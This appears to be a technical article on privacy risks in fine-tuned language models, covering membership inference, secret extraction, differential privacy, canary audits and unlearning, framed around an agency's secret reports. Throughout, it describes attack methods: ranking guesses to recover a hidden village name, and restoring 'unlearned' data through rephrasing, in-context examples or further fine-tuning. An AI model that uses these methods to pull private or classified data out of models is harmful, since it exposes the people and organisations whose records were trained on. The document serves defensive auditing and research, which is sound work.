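| | adapter | 0.1% | 1 | 50% |
| GPT-2-XL (1.5 billion) | all weights | 96.1% | 961 | 4% |
| | adapter | 1.1% | 11 | 50% |
| Llama-2 (7 billion) | all weights | 98.1% | 981 | 2% |
| | adapter | 4.3% | 43 | 49% |

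On a fully fine-tuned Llama-2, a negative would be strong evidence that the article was not in the training set. On GPT-2 with an adapter, neither a positive nor a negative is informative, because the attack flagged used and unused articles equally often. The agency's model is most like the last row, where a negative provides almost no evidence. An officer who is told that a membership test "came back clean" should therefore ask how many known training reports the same test flagged on the same model.

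A looser threshold can make a negative more informative. At a 1% false positive rate, EZ-MIA detected 66.3% of the Wikipedia training passages, so a negative would lower a 50% prior chance that a passage was in the training data to 25%. That threshold is better for an officer looking for evidence of absence, though an attacker might not prefer it. On Llama-2 with an adapter, however, the attack detected only 17.6% at the same threshold, so a negative would still leave the chance at 45%.

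Testing many reports together is more useful. Suppose the officer wants to know whether engineers trained a model on a batch of 1,000 reports, and the attack works as it did on Llama-2 with an adapter. The attack should flag about 43 reports if the engineers used the batch and about 1 if they didn't. A count of 1 would be good evidence that the engineers didn't use most of the batch, but it couldn't rule out their having used any particular report.

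The multiplier of 140 is also imprecise. A false positive rate of 0.1% on 10,000 unused passages is only ten passages, and a count that small could easily be off by a factor of nearly two. The true multiplier could therefore be anywhere from about 80 to 280. That range hardly matters to someone who started with an estimate of 50%, but it could matter to someone who started at 1%.

### Tests that never consult the model

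All these calculations assume that the used and unused texts are otherwise alike. If they aren't, a test can separate them without measuring anything about the model. Das, Zhang and Tramèr (2024), in *Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models*, showed that this problem was common. They tested simple methods that didn't use a model, called *blind baselines*, on eight published collections of used and unused texts, some with images. On every collection, these methods separated the two groups better than the best published attack.

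WikiMIA, a popular collection, takes its training texts from Wikipedia pages about events before 2017 and its unused texts from pages about events in 2023 or later. A program that only looked for dates caught 52.3% of the training texts at a 5% false positive rate. A classifier based on which words appeared caught 94.7%. The best published attack, which had access to the model, caught 43.2%. In a collection of old books, a test based on small formatting differences, such as web links ending in ".htm" in the used books and ".html" in the unused ones, caught 55.1% of the used books at a 1% false positive rate, compared with 18.8% for the best attack.

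Maricato extended this criticism to attacks that only sample a model's answers. On a benchmark where the unused texts came from an official random split, adding the best sampling signal to a word-based classifier raised its AUROC by only 0.009, which could have been chance. But sampling also recovered the exact email address or telephone number from 83 of 500 training documents, which a blind baseline can't do. The model didn't produce those details after an unrelated prefix. Maricato concludes that audits should report which documents leak rather than a single average, which is similar to Carlini and colleagues' argument about Attack A.

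This is much less of a problem for the two attacks on fine-tuned models. Chen and colleagues ran a word-based classifier on their own data as a check, and it did no better than chance. Ilić and colleagues drew their used and unused passages from the same dataset, although they don't report a blind baseline. Maricato tested models trained on very large general collections, where each document leaves a fainter trace, and used only the models' sampled answers.

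### Why outsiders cannot count false alarms

*Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data* (Zhang, Das and colleagues, 2024) raises a more fundamental objection. Its example is an author or newspaper that wants to prove in court that a company trained a model on its work. To show that a positive result is unlikely to be a false alarm, the plaintiff would have to know how the same model would have behaved without that work in its training data. The plaintiff can't find this out, because it doesn't know what else was in the training data and can't afford to train another large model.

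Substitutes for that missing model don't work well. Das and colleagues found that articles from after the training date differ from earlier ones in subject and style. Unpublished drafts of the same article seem better, but publishing the final version changes what other people write. Zhang and colleagues imagine that J. K. Rowling picked the name "Harry Potter" at random from a list that also included "Leo Osborne". A company could remove every line of the books from its training data, and its model could still assign "Harry Potter" a much higher probability because the data included reviews, fan pages and encyclopedia articles. Comparing the two names would wrongly suggest that the company had used the books.

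Similar texts also cause false alarms on a smaller scale. In *On the Discredibility of Membership Inference Attacks*, Rezaei and Liu (2022) found that attacks often flag unused records that closely resemble training records. The attacks could identify a group of records that the model had memorised, but could not reliably identify which of them were in the training set. That is a serious flaw in a lawsuit about one record, but it matters less to the agency. If the test flags an unused report about the radar fault because the model was trained on fifty others, the result is wrong about that report but correctly indicates that the model has learned something about the fault.

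### Choosing at random what to leave out

Because the agency holds the archive and controls the training, it can, unlike the newspaper, leave out randomly chosen reports before training and later compare the attack's results on those reports with its results on the ones used in training. Zhang and colleagues accept that researchers who control the training data can measure false positives this way. They object that the result holds only for that model and that data, but the agency doesn't need it to hold for any others.

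The details matter, because a careless hold-out can bring back the problems above:

1. Put related reports into groups, so that all fifty reports of the radar fault stay together.
2. Choose groups at random to leave out, until they contain perhaps 5,000 reports. This costs the agency about 7% of its training data.
3. Clean and filter both sets in exactly the same way.
4. Train the adapter on the rest.
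5. Try to separate the two sets with a word-based classifier that never consults the model. It should do no better than chance.
6. Run the membership attacks on both sets and count the flags in each.

If the agency skips the grouping, the model will look safer than it is. If forty-nine radar reports are used in training and one is left out, the omitted report will look as if it had been used too. The agency would then need a stricter threshold to keep false positives at 0.1%, and the attack would appear to catch fewer reports. Grouping is also the hardest step, since nobody has listed most of the secrets or the reports that share them. Filtering is easy to get wrong too. On Maricato's randomly split benchmark, a word-based classifier still reached an AUROC of 0.646, possibly because unused texts that overlapped heavily with the training data had been removed.

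In the running example, the agency has already trained on all 75,000 reports, so it has no random hold-out. Reports written since then may be a poor substitute, because even a short gap in time can matter. Das and colleagues found that scientific papers from March 2023 were about 25 times more likely than those from February to contain "GPT-4" or a marker from one conference's template. The agency would do better to train a second adapter with the same settings on a random part of the archive and hold out the rest. As with the invented depots, the results would apply only indirectly to the first adapter.

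An average over the archive may also be wrong for the depot's report, which could be unusually easy or hard to detect. For the few reports that matter most, the agency could train several dozen adapters with and without each report and compare their losses on it, as in the shadow-model method.

A canary test doesn't need a hold-out set. If a village name is picked at random from 10,000 and planted in a training report, a model that wasn't influenced by the choice would rank that name in its top ten at most 0.1% of the time. Zhang and colleagues prove this for any model and any training method. The proof fails if the choice affects other training reports, as the choice of Harry Potter's name affected text across the web, so the planted name must appear nowhere else in the training data.

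### When membership is itself the secret

Revealing that the depot's report was in the training data is usually harmless, because an attacker needs the report's text to run the test, and anyone with that text already knows where the fuel is. It is also usually harmless to reveal membership for a public field manual, or for routine forms if everyone knows that the agency trained on all of them. A positive result could still confirm that a leaked document is genuine, and someone who knows the report's wording but not the village could test every village name in turn, which is the ranking attack described earlier.

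In other cases, the presence of a harmless text in the training set may itself be sensitive. If the HIV clinic trained its model on everything in its patients' files, an insurer could test whether a customer's letter about a broken arm was in the training set. A positive result would suggest that the customer attends the clinic, even though the letter doesn't mention HIV. Carlini and colleagues consider it a privacy violation to identify even a few people reliably in a sensitive medical dataset.

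Suppose the insurer tests letters from 10,000 customers, of whom ten attend the clinic, with an attack that catches 14% of training records at a 0.1% false positive rate. It would expect to flag one or two real patients and about ten other people, so a flagged customer would have only a 12% chance of being a patient. If the insurer already thought a customer was as likely as not to be a patient, a positive result would make it almost certain. The insurer could also harm the people it wrongly flagged if it acted on the results.

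Attacks on medical text can be quite accurate on average. *In-Context Probing for Membership Inference in Fine-Tuned Language Models* (Lu, Chi et al., 2025) puts related text in front of a record and measures how much this lowers the model's loss. The loss usually drops only a little for a training record, because the model has already learned most of what it can from that record. On a set of medical consultations, the attack reached an AUROC of 0.942, compared with 0.847 for an earlier method. A hospital needs to know how many patients the attack would identify at a 0.1% false positive rate, which these figures don't show.

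Intelligence material has the same problem when someone outside the agency holds the original. If a militia commander runs an old message through the test and gets a positive result, the commander learns that the agency intercepted it. If a foreign government obtains a satellite image without its markings, a positive result from a model trained on such images would suggest that the image is genuine and that the agency had it. The government might then work out which satellite took it.

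An organisation that offers only query access can make these attacks harder by withholding the model's probabilities, which EZ-MIA, the window attack and the attack on medical text all need. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Information security manual December 2025 changes* (2025) added a recommendation to prevent AI systems from exposing exact confidence scores. Withholding the probabilities gives no protection once the weights cross the boundary, because anyone who has the weights can compute the probabilities. Differential privacy offers stronger protection because it limits how far any attack's true positive rate can exceed its false positive rate.

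## Differential privacy as a limit set during training

Differential privacy limits how much any one record can influence the trained model. The limit holds against every attack, including future ones, and whatever a recipient does with the weights, so it covers both weight access and query access. A failed attack, by contrast, is evidence only about that attack. However, the limit applies to each record separately, so a secret that appears in many records can have more influence than the limit allows for one.

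### What epsilon and delta mean

Take two training sets, D and D′, that are identical except that only one of them includes the depot's report. Training involves chance, so each set could produce many different models. Let S be any group of possible models, such as all those that answer "Karsholt" when someone asks where the fuel is. Training is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every such pair of sets, in either order, and for every S,

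P(D produces a model in S) ≤ e^ε × P(D′ produces a model in S) + δ

The Greek letters are epsilon and delta. A smaller epsilon means a tighter limit. At ε = 0.1 the factor e^ε is 1.1, at ε = 1 it is 2.7, and at ε = 5 it is 148. If 1 in 10,000 models trained without the depot's report would answer "Karsholt", then at ε = 5 at most about 148 in 10,000 models trained with it would.

Delta is an allowance for outcomes that break the ratio, and it should be tiny. Noor and colleagues set it to 1 in 100,000 in the fine-tuning experiments described earlier. A procedure that published each report in full with that probability would satisfy the definition, and with 75,000 reports it would publish an average of 0.75 reports. Training with added noise doesn't fail in this way, but an agency with a secret archive has good reason to choose a much smaller delta. Google limited delta to about 1 in 9 billion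 for VaultGemma.

### Clipping and noise

The standard method changes how the computer updates the weights. Mitchell, Andrew and colleagues (2026), in *Advancing the State-of-the-Art in Empirical Privacy Auditing*, describe a version for fine-tuning. Each training step goes roughly as follows:

1. Pick reports at random, giving each the same small chance of selection.
2. For each selected report, calculate its *gradient*, the list of changes to the weights that would make the report more probable.
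3. If the gradient's overall size exceeds a fixed limit C, scale it down to C.
4. Add up the clipped gradients, then add a random number to every entry. The random numbers come from a bell curve whose width is C multiplied by a setting called the noise multiplier.
5. Divide by the expected number of reports and update the weights.

After clipping, one report can change the sum by at most C, and the noise makes a change of that size hard to detect. Software calculates epsilon from the noise multiplier, the chance that a report is selected and the number of steps. Clipping without noise gives no finite epsilon, because someone who knew all the other reports could in principle detect even a small change.

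The model can still learn patterns found in thousands of reports, because the gradients from those reports add up in the same direction, while the noise has no preferred direction.

A small amount of noise provides very little formal protection. In *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models*, Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-2 on invented facts with different amounts of noise. A noise multiplier of 0.3 gave an epsilon of 108, while 0.5 gave 30 and 1.0 gave 6.

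### The ceiling on membership tests

The definition directly limits membership inference. Let S be all the models for which a test concludes that the depot's report was in the training data. If the report was in the data, the probability of landing in S is the true positive rate. If it wasn't, that probability is the false positive rate. So

true positive rate ≤ e^ε × false positive rate + δ

At ε = 5 and a false positive rate of 0.1%, the ceiling is 148.4 × 0.1%, or about 14.8%. Applying the definition to the opposite conclusion, that the report was not used, gives a second ceiling:

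true positive rate ≤ 1 − e^(−ε) × (1 − false positive rate − δ)

The table shows the lower of the two ceilings, with delta at 1 in 100,000.

| Epsilon | Ceiling at 0.1% false positives | Ceiling at 1% false positives |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.27% | 2.7% |
| 2 | 0.74% | 7.4% |
| 5 | 14.8% | 99.3% |
| 8 | 99.97% | 99.97% |

An epsilon of 5 is a weak guarantee even for a single report, because its ceiling would have allowed the 14.0% detection rate that EZ-MIA achieved on an unprotected GPT-2 model.

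Real attacks usually do much worse than the ceiling, which is calculated for the most exposed record and an attacker who may know every other record. Noor and colleagues found that, at epsilons of 3, 5 and 8, a recent membership test did about as well as guessing.

### A secret in fifty reports

The ceiling applies to the depot's location because it appears in one report. The radar fault appears in fifty reports, so their factors multiply, as in the earlier example with a factor of 1.1. A secret in k reports has a factor of e^(kε), or an epsilon of kε.

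With ε = 5, two reports together have an epsilon of 10, and the ceiling at 0.1% false positives is above 99.99%. Fifty reports have an epsilon of 250, which corresponds to a factor of about 10¹⁰⁸. That factor rules out nothing, because no probability can exceed 1. Delta also grows. If it starts at 1 in 100,000, it passes 1 at the fourth report, which alone makes the guarantee empty.

The guarantee for repeated records stays weak even when the worst case is calculated exactly. In *Memorization Is Not Extraction*, Che, Xu and Yuan (2026) calculated the exact largest possible gap between the true and false positive rates for k copies of a record when delta is zero. For two copies at ε = 1, the gap is 0.632, compared with 0.762 under the usual conversion. For fifty copies at ε = 5, the exact gap differs from 1 by less than one part in 10⁵⁴.

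The agency could aim for ε = 5 across all fifty reports by training at ε = 0.1 per report. This would take far more noise, and the target would be met only if no secret appeared in more than fifty reports. A secret in 500 reports would still have a formal ε of 50.

### Proof for one, tests for fifty

At an epsilon of 250, the proof sets no limit on leakage, but this does not mean the secret will leak. Noor and colleagues found that noise corresponding to ε = 5 stopped every extraction, even at fifty repetitions, and their attacks at ε = 3 and ε = 8 also extracted nothing.

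Ramesh and colleagues trained models on data containing invented facts, each of which appeared between 1 and 60 times per pass, for 15 passes. Without noise, the model learned facts that appeared once per pass. At ε = 30, it learned only those that appeared 60 times per pass. At ε = 13 and below, it learned none, although some had appeared 900 times in total. The clipped gradients from the repeated facts were apparently too weak to stand out from the noise. The experiment used only five facts per repetition level, so the thresholds are rough.

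Che and colleagues saw the same thing in a model with 410 million parameters. They planted each canary up to eight times in the training data. When they trained at epsilons from 0.05 to 16, they measured almost no memorisation and extracted nothing. When they trained without noise, memorisation rose from 0.007 for canaries planted once to 0.552 for those planted eight times, on a scale with a maximum of 1.

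If the agency trains at ε = 5, it can prove that the depot's report changed the probability of any outcome by a factor of at most 148, apart from delta. For the radar fault, it has no useful proof and can only report that particular attacks failed to extract it. Noor and colleagues warn that their result of zero doesn't prove extraction is impossible, and their canaries were fixed strings, unlike the radar fault.

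### Protecting a person or a whole document

Engineers choose what counts as one record, so a whole document can have weaker protection than the published epsilon suggests. Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues (2025) report in *VaultGemma* that the model's epsilon of at most 2 applies to each sequence of 1,024 tokens. They packed documents into these sequences, so a long document could occupy several. They also sampled some documents up to seven times, and each repeated sequence counts as a separate record. Under the same scheme, a ten-page report of about 6,650 tokens would take up seven sequences, and the epsilon for the whole report could be as high as 14.

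The agency can avoid this by treating each report as one record, however long it is. During training, the computer would combine the gradients from all parts of a report and then clip the result. This works for the depot if no other report mentions it.

A hospital could limit the influence of each patient, rather than each note, by combining the gradients from all of a patient's notes and limiting the size of the result. The guarantee would then limit what an insurer could learn from the model about whether someone attends the HIV clinic. This reduces accuracy more than a limit on each note, because a patient with 200 notes can influence the model no more than a patient with one. There are also fewer patients than notes, so the noise is larger relative to what the model learns from them. Grouping notes by patient doesn't cover what one patient's notes reveal about someone else. A note about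 a woman's inherited condition reveals something about her brother, whose own record may never mention it.

No grouping of this kind works for the radar fault, because the fault isn't tied to one person. If thirty engineers wrote the fifty reports, a guarantee of ε = 5 per author would still give the fault an epsilon of 150. The agency could group reports by secret, but only for secrets it had listed, and one report may contain several. For a codename that appears in all 75,000 reports, the unit would have to be the entire archive, and a tight guarantee for that unit would leave the trained model little different from the base model.

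### Influence and extraction

Even for a single report, a limit on influence is not quite a limit on extraction. Che and colleagues prove how the two are related. Let κ (kappa) be the chance that an attacker could guess the secret without the report's influence on the model. The ceiling on extraction is then the ceiling on membership tests, with κ in place of the false positive rate:

chance of extraction ≤ e^ε × κ + δ

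If the depot is equally likely to be in any of 10,000 villages and the attacker has one guess, κ is 0.01% and the ceiling at ε = 5 is about 1.5%. With ten guesses, the ceiling is about 15%. If satellite photographs have narrowed the search to twenty villages, κ is 5% for one guess, and the second form of the ceiling applies and gives 99.4%. The same guarantee can therefore protect a secret from an attacker who knows nothing but not from one who knows a fair amount.

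Kappa includes anything the attacker could work out from the rest of the training data. For the radar fault, the other forty-nine reports already give the answer, so κ is close to 1 for each report and the ceiling provides no protection. This is the same problem of the fifty reports, but demonstrating it this way doesn't require multiplying epsilon.

Liu, Evans and Xiong argue in *Beyond Indistinguishability* (2026) that differential privacy and low scores on membership tests are poor substitutes for measuring extraction. Differential privacy limits how much a single training record can raise the chance that a model produces some text, but an extraction attack succeeds if the model produces that text for any reason. A model might recite a famous book even if no single copy in its training data had much influence. Their formal proof is less convincing than this example because it compares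 upper limits on the two risks rather than the success of actual attacks.

This is compatible with the limit on extraction that Che and colleagues derive, because their limit is useful only when κ is small. If a model trained with a valid guarantee reveals a secret more often than the agency can tolerate, the secret must have been fairly easy to guess already. The agency might still care, because the model's output would confirm a rumour.

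Liu, Evans and Xiong propose measuring extraction directly, by estimating how many queries the best possible attacker would need to get a protected passage. That number would be more useful than epsilon to an official deciding how many queries to allow, but someone has to list the protected passages first. Che and colleagues show that an attacker can still extract a secret from a model that passes loss-based membership tests, so the agency should run both membership and extraction tests.

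### Auditing the guarantee with canaries

The proof covers the method on paper, and the code may not follow it. A programmer might clip the average gradient of a batch instead of each report's gradient, and the stated epsilon would then be false. Auditors look for such errors by attacking a model trained with canaries and rearranging the membership ceiling:

ε ≥ ln((true positive rate − δ) / false positive rate)

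*SnapAudit* (2025) uses this formula with a cautious estimate of each rate. If an attack flags 30% of the canaries at a 0.1% false positive rate, ε must be at least 5.7, so a claim of ε = 5 is false. If it flags only 2% at the same false positive rate, ε must be at least 3, which is consistent with the claim. An audit can therefore only give a lower bound on the real leakage. A low bound may mean that the training was private or that the attack was weak.

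Running a separate training for every trial would take a great deal of computation. In 2023 Steinke and colleagues showed how to audit a single run by preparing many canaries and guessing which ones the trainer had used. *Optimizing Canaries for Privacy Auditing with Metagradient Descent* (2025) explains that the floor on privacy loss depends on the numbers of canaries, guesses and correct guesses.

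Such an audit needs hundreds of canaries. Suppose a coin flip decides whether each canary goes in. At ε = 5, ignoring delta, an auditor could guess correctly up to 99.3% of the time, so 200 correct guesses out of 200 could happen 26% of the time. The agency couldn't disprove a claim of ε = 5 at the usual 95% confidence even with that perfect score, and would need about 450 canaries to do so.

The choice of canary also affects how much leakage an audit detects. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Efficient, End-to-End, and Tight DP Auditing* (2025) reports that the original single-run method gave loose floors and that Panda and colleagues later used it to design better canaries for language models. Their canaries pair two rare tokens that never appear next to each other in the training data. Mitchell and colleagues instead used strange but still language-like emails, which they generated by making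 the base model's word choices more random. Under differential privacy, these canaries showed leakage in some cases where all the other kinds showed little.

Canaries must also be hard to guess. Che and colleagues tested a model trained at ε = 4 and found that guessing alone reproduced 32.1% of the canaries that had less than about 9 bits of uncertainty, and none of the 39 canaries above that level. An auditor who counted the correct guesses as extractions would wrongly conclude that the guarantee had failed.

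Auditors can repeat canaries to test whether a model leaks secrets that several records share, as Mitchell and colleagues suggest. This is the most useful part of an audit for the agency, because the proof covers single reports but not the radar fault, which appears in several. Abdelghafar and colleagues fairly object that canaries alter the training and measure leakage only for the planted items, but the agency has no proof for shared secrets that it could use instead.

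Marek, Rossi and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Empirical Privacy Protection for Adaptations of Large Language Models*, compared real attacks across four fine-tuning methods and six datasets. For LoRA at ε = 8, a strong membership attack had an average AUROC of 0.71 on text similar to the base model's original training data and 0.64 on unfamiliar text. Without differential privacy, the scores were 1.00 and 0.93. They conclude that familiar data is at greater risk under the same guarantee, which would mean somewhat lower risk for an agency whose reports look nothing like web text.

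Some of their other scores look too high. At ε = 0.1, the definition caps the AUROC at about 0.525, yet fine-tuning all the weights gave an average of 0.75 on the familiar text. Either the guarantee didn't hold or something other than leakage separated the used texts from the unused ones, and the comparison at ε = 8 may have the same problem.

### The cost in accuracy

Noise also hides information that the agency wants the model to learn. Noor and colleagues tested how accurately their models could classify the relationship between two sentences into one of three categories. Adding noise at ε = 5 cut accuracy from 80.7% with clipping alone to 47.4% for Llama, from 86.3% to 73.8% for Gemma 2, and from 63.9% to 32.4% for VaultGemma, about the same as guessing.

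Better settings might reduce these losses. Training adds the noise once per batch, so a large batch dilutes it. Noor and colleagues used batches of 64 examples, while Sinha and colleagues used about 518,000 sequences per batch. But settings that help the model learn from the archive could also help it learn the radar fault. The attacks may have extracted nothing at fifty repetitions partly because the models learned little from any of their data, so the agency would have to repeat the attacks after improving its training.

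Training with differential privacy impairs a model's learning of facts more than its learning of style. Ramesh and colleagues fine-tuned a 6-billion-parameter model on about 20,000 Wikipedia articles, including 124 on AI topics too recent for the base model to know. They then had the model write articles on those topics and measured the share of claims that were correct. The base model scored 32.9%. Ordinary fine-tuning raised this to 37.7%, but fine-tuning at ε = 16 gave only 33.8%, and at ε = 8 only 31.6%, no better than the base model. The loss still fell during training at ε = 8, so the model was learning something, probably how such articles are written.

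The agency might welcome a model that picks up report formats and abbreviations without the facts. Unfortunately, the privately trained models made false statements where facts were missing. A contractor who asked about the radar might get a confident description of a fault that doesn't exist, which would protect the secret but could ground working equipment.

Private training from scratch makes a model even less useful. VaultGemma answered 11.2% of a set of trivia questions correctly, compared with 39.8% for the similar-sized Gemma 3. Sinha and colleagues judged it about as useful overall as ordinary models from five years earlier. The agency can avoid this additional loss by starting from an ordinary public model, because only the fine-tuning uses secret reports.

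### Why a finished model needs retraining

The agency can't add differential privacy to the adapter it already has. To choose the right amount of noise, engineers need a limit on how much any one report could have changed the weights, and training without clipping gives them no usable limit. Adding noise to the finished weights anyway would damage the model, and they still couldn't calculate an epsilon.

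Continuing to train the old adapter with clipping and noise wouldn't work either because, as Sinha and colleagues point out, private fine-tuning doesn't erase what a model memorised earlier. The agency has to discard the adapter and train a new one from the public base model, without using the old one at any stage. If engineers used the old adapter to select or rewrite the reports, for example, secrets could reach the new model in a way that clipping doesn't limit.

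Each further model trained on the same reports and released weakens the guarantee. If the agency trained a new version every quarter at ε = 5, a contractor who kept all four could compare them, and the epsilons would add up to 20 after a year, even for the depot's single report.

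## Unlearning and the tests of whether it worked

Unlike differential privacy, *unlearning* is for a model that is already trained. It changes the weights so that the model behaves as if it had never been trained on certain data, the *forget set*, while keeping what it learned from the rest, the *retain set*. In the fuel depot example, the forget set might be the depot's report and the fifty reports of the radar fault, which leaves 74,949 reports in the retain set.

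Much of the demand for unlearning comes from privacy law. People in the EU can ask a company to erase their data, and retraining a large model after every request would be very expensive. The agency needs more from unlearning than a company does, because the model may leave the agency's control.

### Exact and approximate unlearning

Because training involves chance, nobody can define success as arriving at one particular model. Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2019), in *Machine Unlearning*, compare probabilities instead. Unlearning is *exact* if, for every group S of possible models,

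P(training on everything, then unlearning, gives a model in S) = P(training on the retain set alone gives a model in S)

This definition is stricter than differential privacy, which allows each record a small influence on the model. Retraining from scratch without the forget set meets the definition automatically.

*Approximate* unlearning only has to come close, and a few methods include a proof of how close. *Auditing of Unlearning Algorithms* (Sarmasarkar, Koloskova and Koyejo, 2026) describes *certified* unlearning, which allows the two probabilities to differ by the same e^ε and δ as in differential privacy. The guarantee covers the whole forget set at once, so removing the fifty reports of the radar fault doesn't multiply epsilon by fifty, but somebody still has to find all fifty. Most certificates assume that the loss is *convex*, which means roughly that it has a single valley. A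 neural network's loss has many valleys, and most unlearning methods for language models have no certificate.

### Training in shards

Bourtoule and colleagues make exact unlearning cheaper by preparing for it. Their scheme is called SISA, for sharded, isolated, sliced and aggregated training:

1. Divide the training data into shards, with each record in only one of them.
2. Train a separate model on each shard.
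3. Within a shard, add the data one slice at a time and save a checkpoint before each new slice.
4. Combine the models' answers, for example by majority vote.
5. To delete a record, go back to the last checkpoint before its slice and retrain that one model from there without it.

With 20 shards of 50 slices each, deleting 8 records from a shopping dataset was 4.63 times faster than retraining, and accuracy fell by less than two percentage points. On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, deleting 39 records was only 1.36 times faster, and accuracy fell by more than 19 points. Starting from a model already trained on other data reduced the accuracy loss to about two points. This is encouraging for adapters, which always start from a trained model.

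Under SISA, the agency could have trained twenty adapters on 3,750 reports each. To delete the depot's report, it would then retrain only the adapter whose shard contained it. But if it had spread the reports at random, the fifty reports of the radar fault would have landed in about 18 of the 20 shards, and deleting them would mean retraining almost everything. Bourtoule and colleagues suggest grouping the data that people are most likely to want deleted, but that would help only with secrets the agency had already listed. The agency would also have to run all twenty adapters for every token. It is too late to use SISA here because the agency trained a single adapter on the whole archive.

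### Raising the loss and disrupting activations

The simplest approximate method, *gradient ascent*, runs training backwards to raise the loss on the forget set. The loss has no upper limit, so ascent on its own soon wrecks the model. *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) reports that a model treated this way scored zero on questions about both the forgotten texts and the texts it should have retained.

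Engineers therefore usually add a second term and minimise

−(loss on the forget set) + α × (loss on the retain set)

where α sets the importance of retaining. A related method, negative preference optimisation (NPO), treats the forgotten text as an answer the model should avoid and limits how hard training can push against it.

During training, representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU) pushes the model's activations in certain layers towards a random direction when the model processes text from the forget set. For other text, it keeps the activations close to their original values. Other methods train the model to give a substitute answer, such as "I don't know" or a false one.

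### Comparison with a retrained model

Researchers usually judge unlearning against a model retrained on the retain set alone, which doesn't always score zero on the forget set. Zhang and colleagues used the MUSE benchmark, in which the forget set is the Harry Potter novels and the retain set includes fan-written articles about them. They scored answers to questions about the novels out of 100, by how closely the wording matched the correct answers. The original model scored 59.4. The retrained model still scored 28.9 because the articles cover the same stories. Gradient ascent with a retain term lowered the original model's score to 2.9.

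Unlearning can push a probability so low that an attacker could notice. Suppose the base model gives "Karsholt" a probability of 1 in 10,000 and unlearning lowers it to 1 in a billion. The unlearned model will almost never name the village, but someone who has both sets of weights can look for the place name whose probability fell the most. Tiwary, Srivastava and Prathosh (2026), in *Widen the Gap, Hide the Gap*, point out that visible signs of deletion reveal both that the data was there and that somebody wanted it removed.

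Even a perfect match with the retrained model's outputs may not show that unlearning worked. In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) trained one model on a billion tokens of English and a billion of Korean, and a second, equally small model on the English alone. They then trained the bilingual model to match the English-only model's output probabilities on text in both languages, until almost no difference remained. No test of outputs on such text could have distinguished the two. But when the researchers then trained both models on Korean, the formerly bilingual one learned it much faster.

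A pass on this test therefore shows that the model behaves like a retrained one on the texts the testers tried. That is most of what matters if the contractors can only query the model. If they have the weights, they can train it further, and the test doesn't measure what that training would restore.

### Questions about the forgotten material

Many benchmarks consist of questions about what the model should have forgotten. A pass shows only that the model doesn't answer those questions correctly in that wording. Doshi and Stickland (2024), in *Does Unlearning Truly Unlearn?*, tested two unlearning methods, including RMU, on hazardous biology and similar subjects, and found that rephrasing a question or putting five worked examples before it could increase accuracy more than tenfold.

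The same thing happens with private records. In *PrivUn*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a 3-billion-parameter model on news articles and emails from the Enron collection, then applied 19 unlearning methods to a fifth of the private details in the emails. They asked the model for people's details, such as email addresses, directly, with examples in the prompt, and after fine-tuning it on 50 examples. The table gives the percentage of details the model revealed after a few of the methods. The last column gives its score on questions about the news articles, which it was supposed to retain.

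| Model | Asked directly | With examples | After fine-tuning | News score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 14.5 | 29.9 | 60.6 | 27.4 |
| Retrained without the emails | 0.02 | 5.0 | 13.1 | 26.7 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.5 | 0.5 | 54.3 | 26.7 |
| NPO | 0.5 | 0.2 | 56.8 | 23.8 |
| Preferring a substitute answer | 0 | 30.6 | 66.0 | 10.0 |
| RMU | 0 | 0 | 18.3 | 8.4 |

The model trained with the substitute-answer method got a perfect unlearning score on direct questions, but leaked as much as the original model when the prompt included examples. One method that trained the model on wrong answers increased leakage even on direct questions, raising the share of correct details from 14.5% to 30.7%.

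### Membership tests after unlearning

If unlearning worked, a membership test should be unable to distinguish the forgotten records from records the model never saw. That result is informative only if the test could distinguish them before unlearning. Chen and colleagues ran a common membership test on their original model and got an AUROC of 0.436, which is worse than guessing. After unlearning, the AUROC was 0.424, which an auditor who hadn't seen the first figure might have reported as a success.

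Unlearning can also push a membership score too far. MUSE includes a score that is zero when a model matches the retrained one. On news articles, Zhang and colleagues' original model scored −99.8, and NPO with a retain term moved the score to +107.2, so the forgotten articles stood out about as much as before, but in the opposite direction.

Sarmasarkar and colleagues use membership tests to audit the unlearning procedure rather than a single model. In each of many runs, they train on the retain set plus a random half of a pool of records, then unlearn that half. They never train on the other half. An auditor who sees the unlearned model guesses which half each record was in. If the procedure works, the guesses should be little better than chance. Guesses that are much better than chance give a lower bound on epsilon, as in the canary audits of differential privacy.

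On an image classifier, two methods with valid certificates had very low floors, but gradient ascent had a floor of 79.5 and continued training on the retain set had one of 81.5. An epsilon that large is worthless as a guarantee. The highest floor, 142.5, came from a method that does have a certificate, but its proof assumes a convex loss, and the classifier's loss isn't convex. An official who receives a certificate should therefore ask whether its assumptions hold for the model.

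The results differed for text, where the floor for gradient ascent was only 0.17 on a small model trained on Shakespeare. But this audit can miss a great deal. For one certified method, the floor stayed near zero even when the researchers set the promised epsilon to 100,000, which is too large to guarantee anything.

### Retraining on related facts

Suppose the agency plants 200 invented depots in its reports, trains an adapter on them and then unlearns all 200. It then retrains the model on 160 of them. Those 160 give no clue to the locations of the other 40, so if the model starts giving those 40 locations correctly, they must have remained in the weights after unlearning.

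Deeb and Roger introduced this test in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* (2024). They used sets of facts in which knowing some doesn't help anyone guess the others, such as the years of twentieth-century events. They made an 8-billion-parameter model unlearn all the facts in a set, using gradient ascent with a retain term, RMU or training on wrong answers. They then retrained it on 628 of the facts and tested it with multiple-choice questions on another 157. Every method failed on facts the model had learned in its original training. The retrained models recovered at least 88% of the accuracy that the original model had after the same retraining.

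The result was different for facts learned in fine-tuning, which matter more to the agency. Deeb and Roger fine-tuned the model on invented names and birthdays, then tried to remove them with the unlearning methods. RMU failed again. With the other two methods, the recovered accuracy was less than 35% of the original model's, and so less than 35% in absolute terms. A model that had never seen the birthdays scored up to 31.2% on the same test, so these two methods had come close to removing them. Deeb and Roger warned against relying on this result because they had tried only one such dataset.

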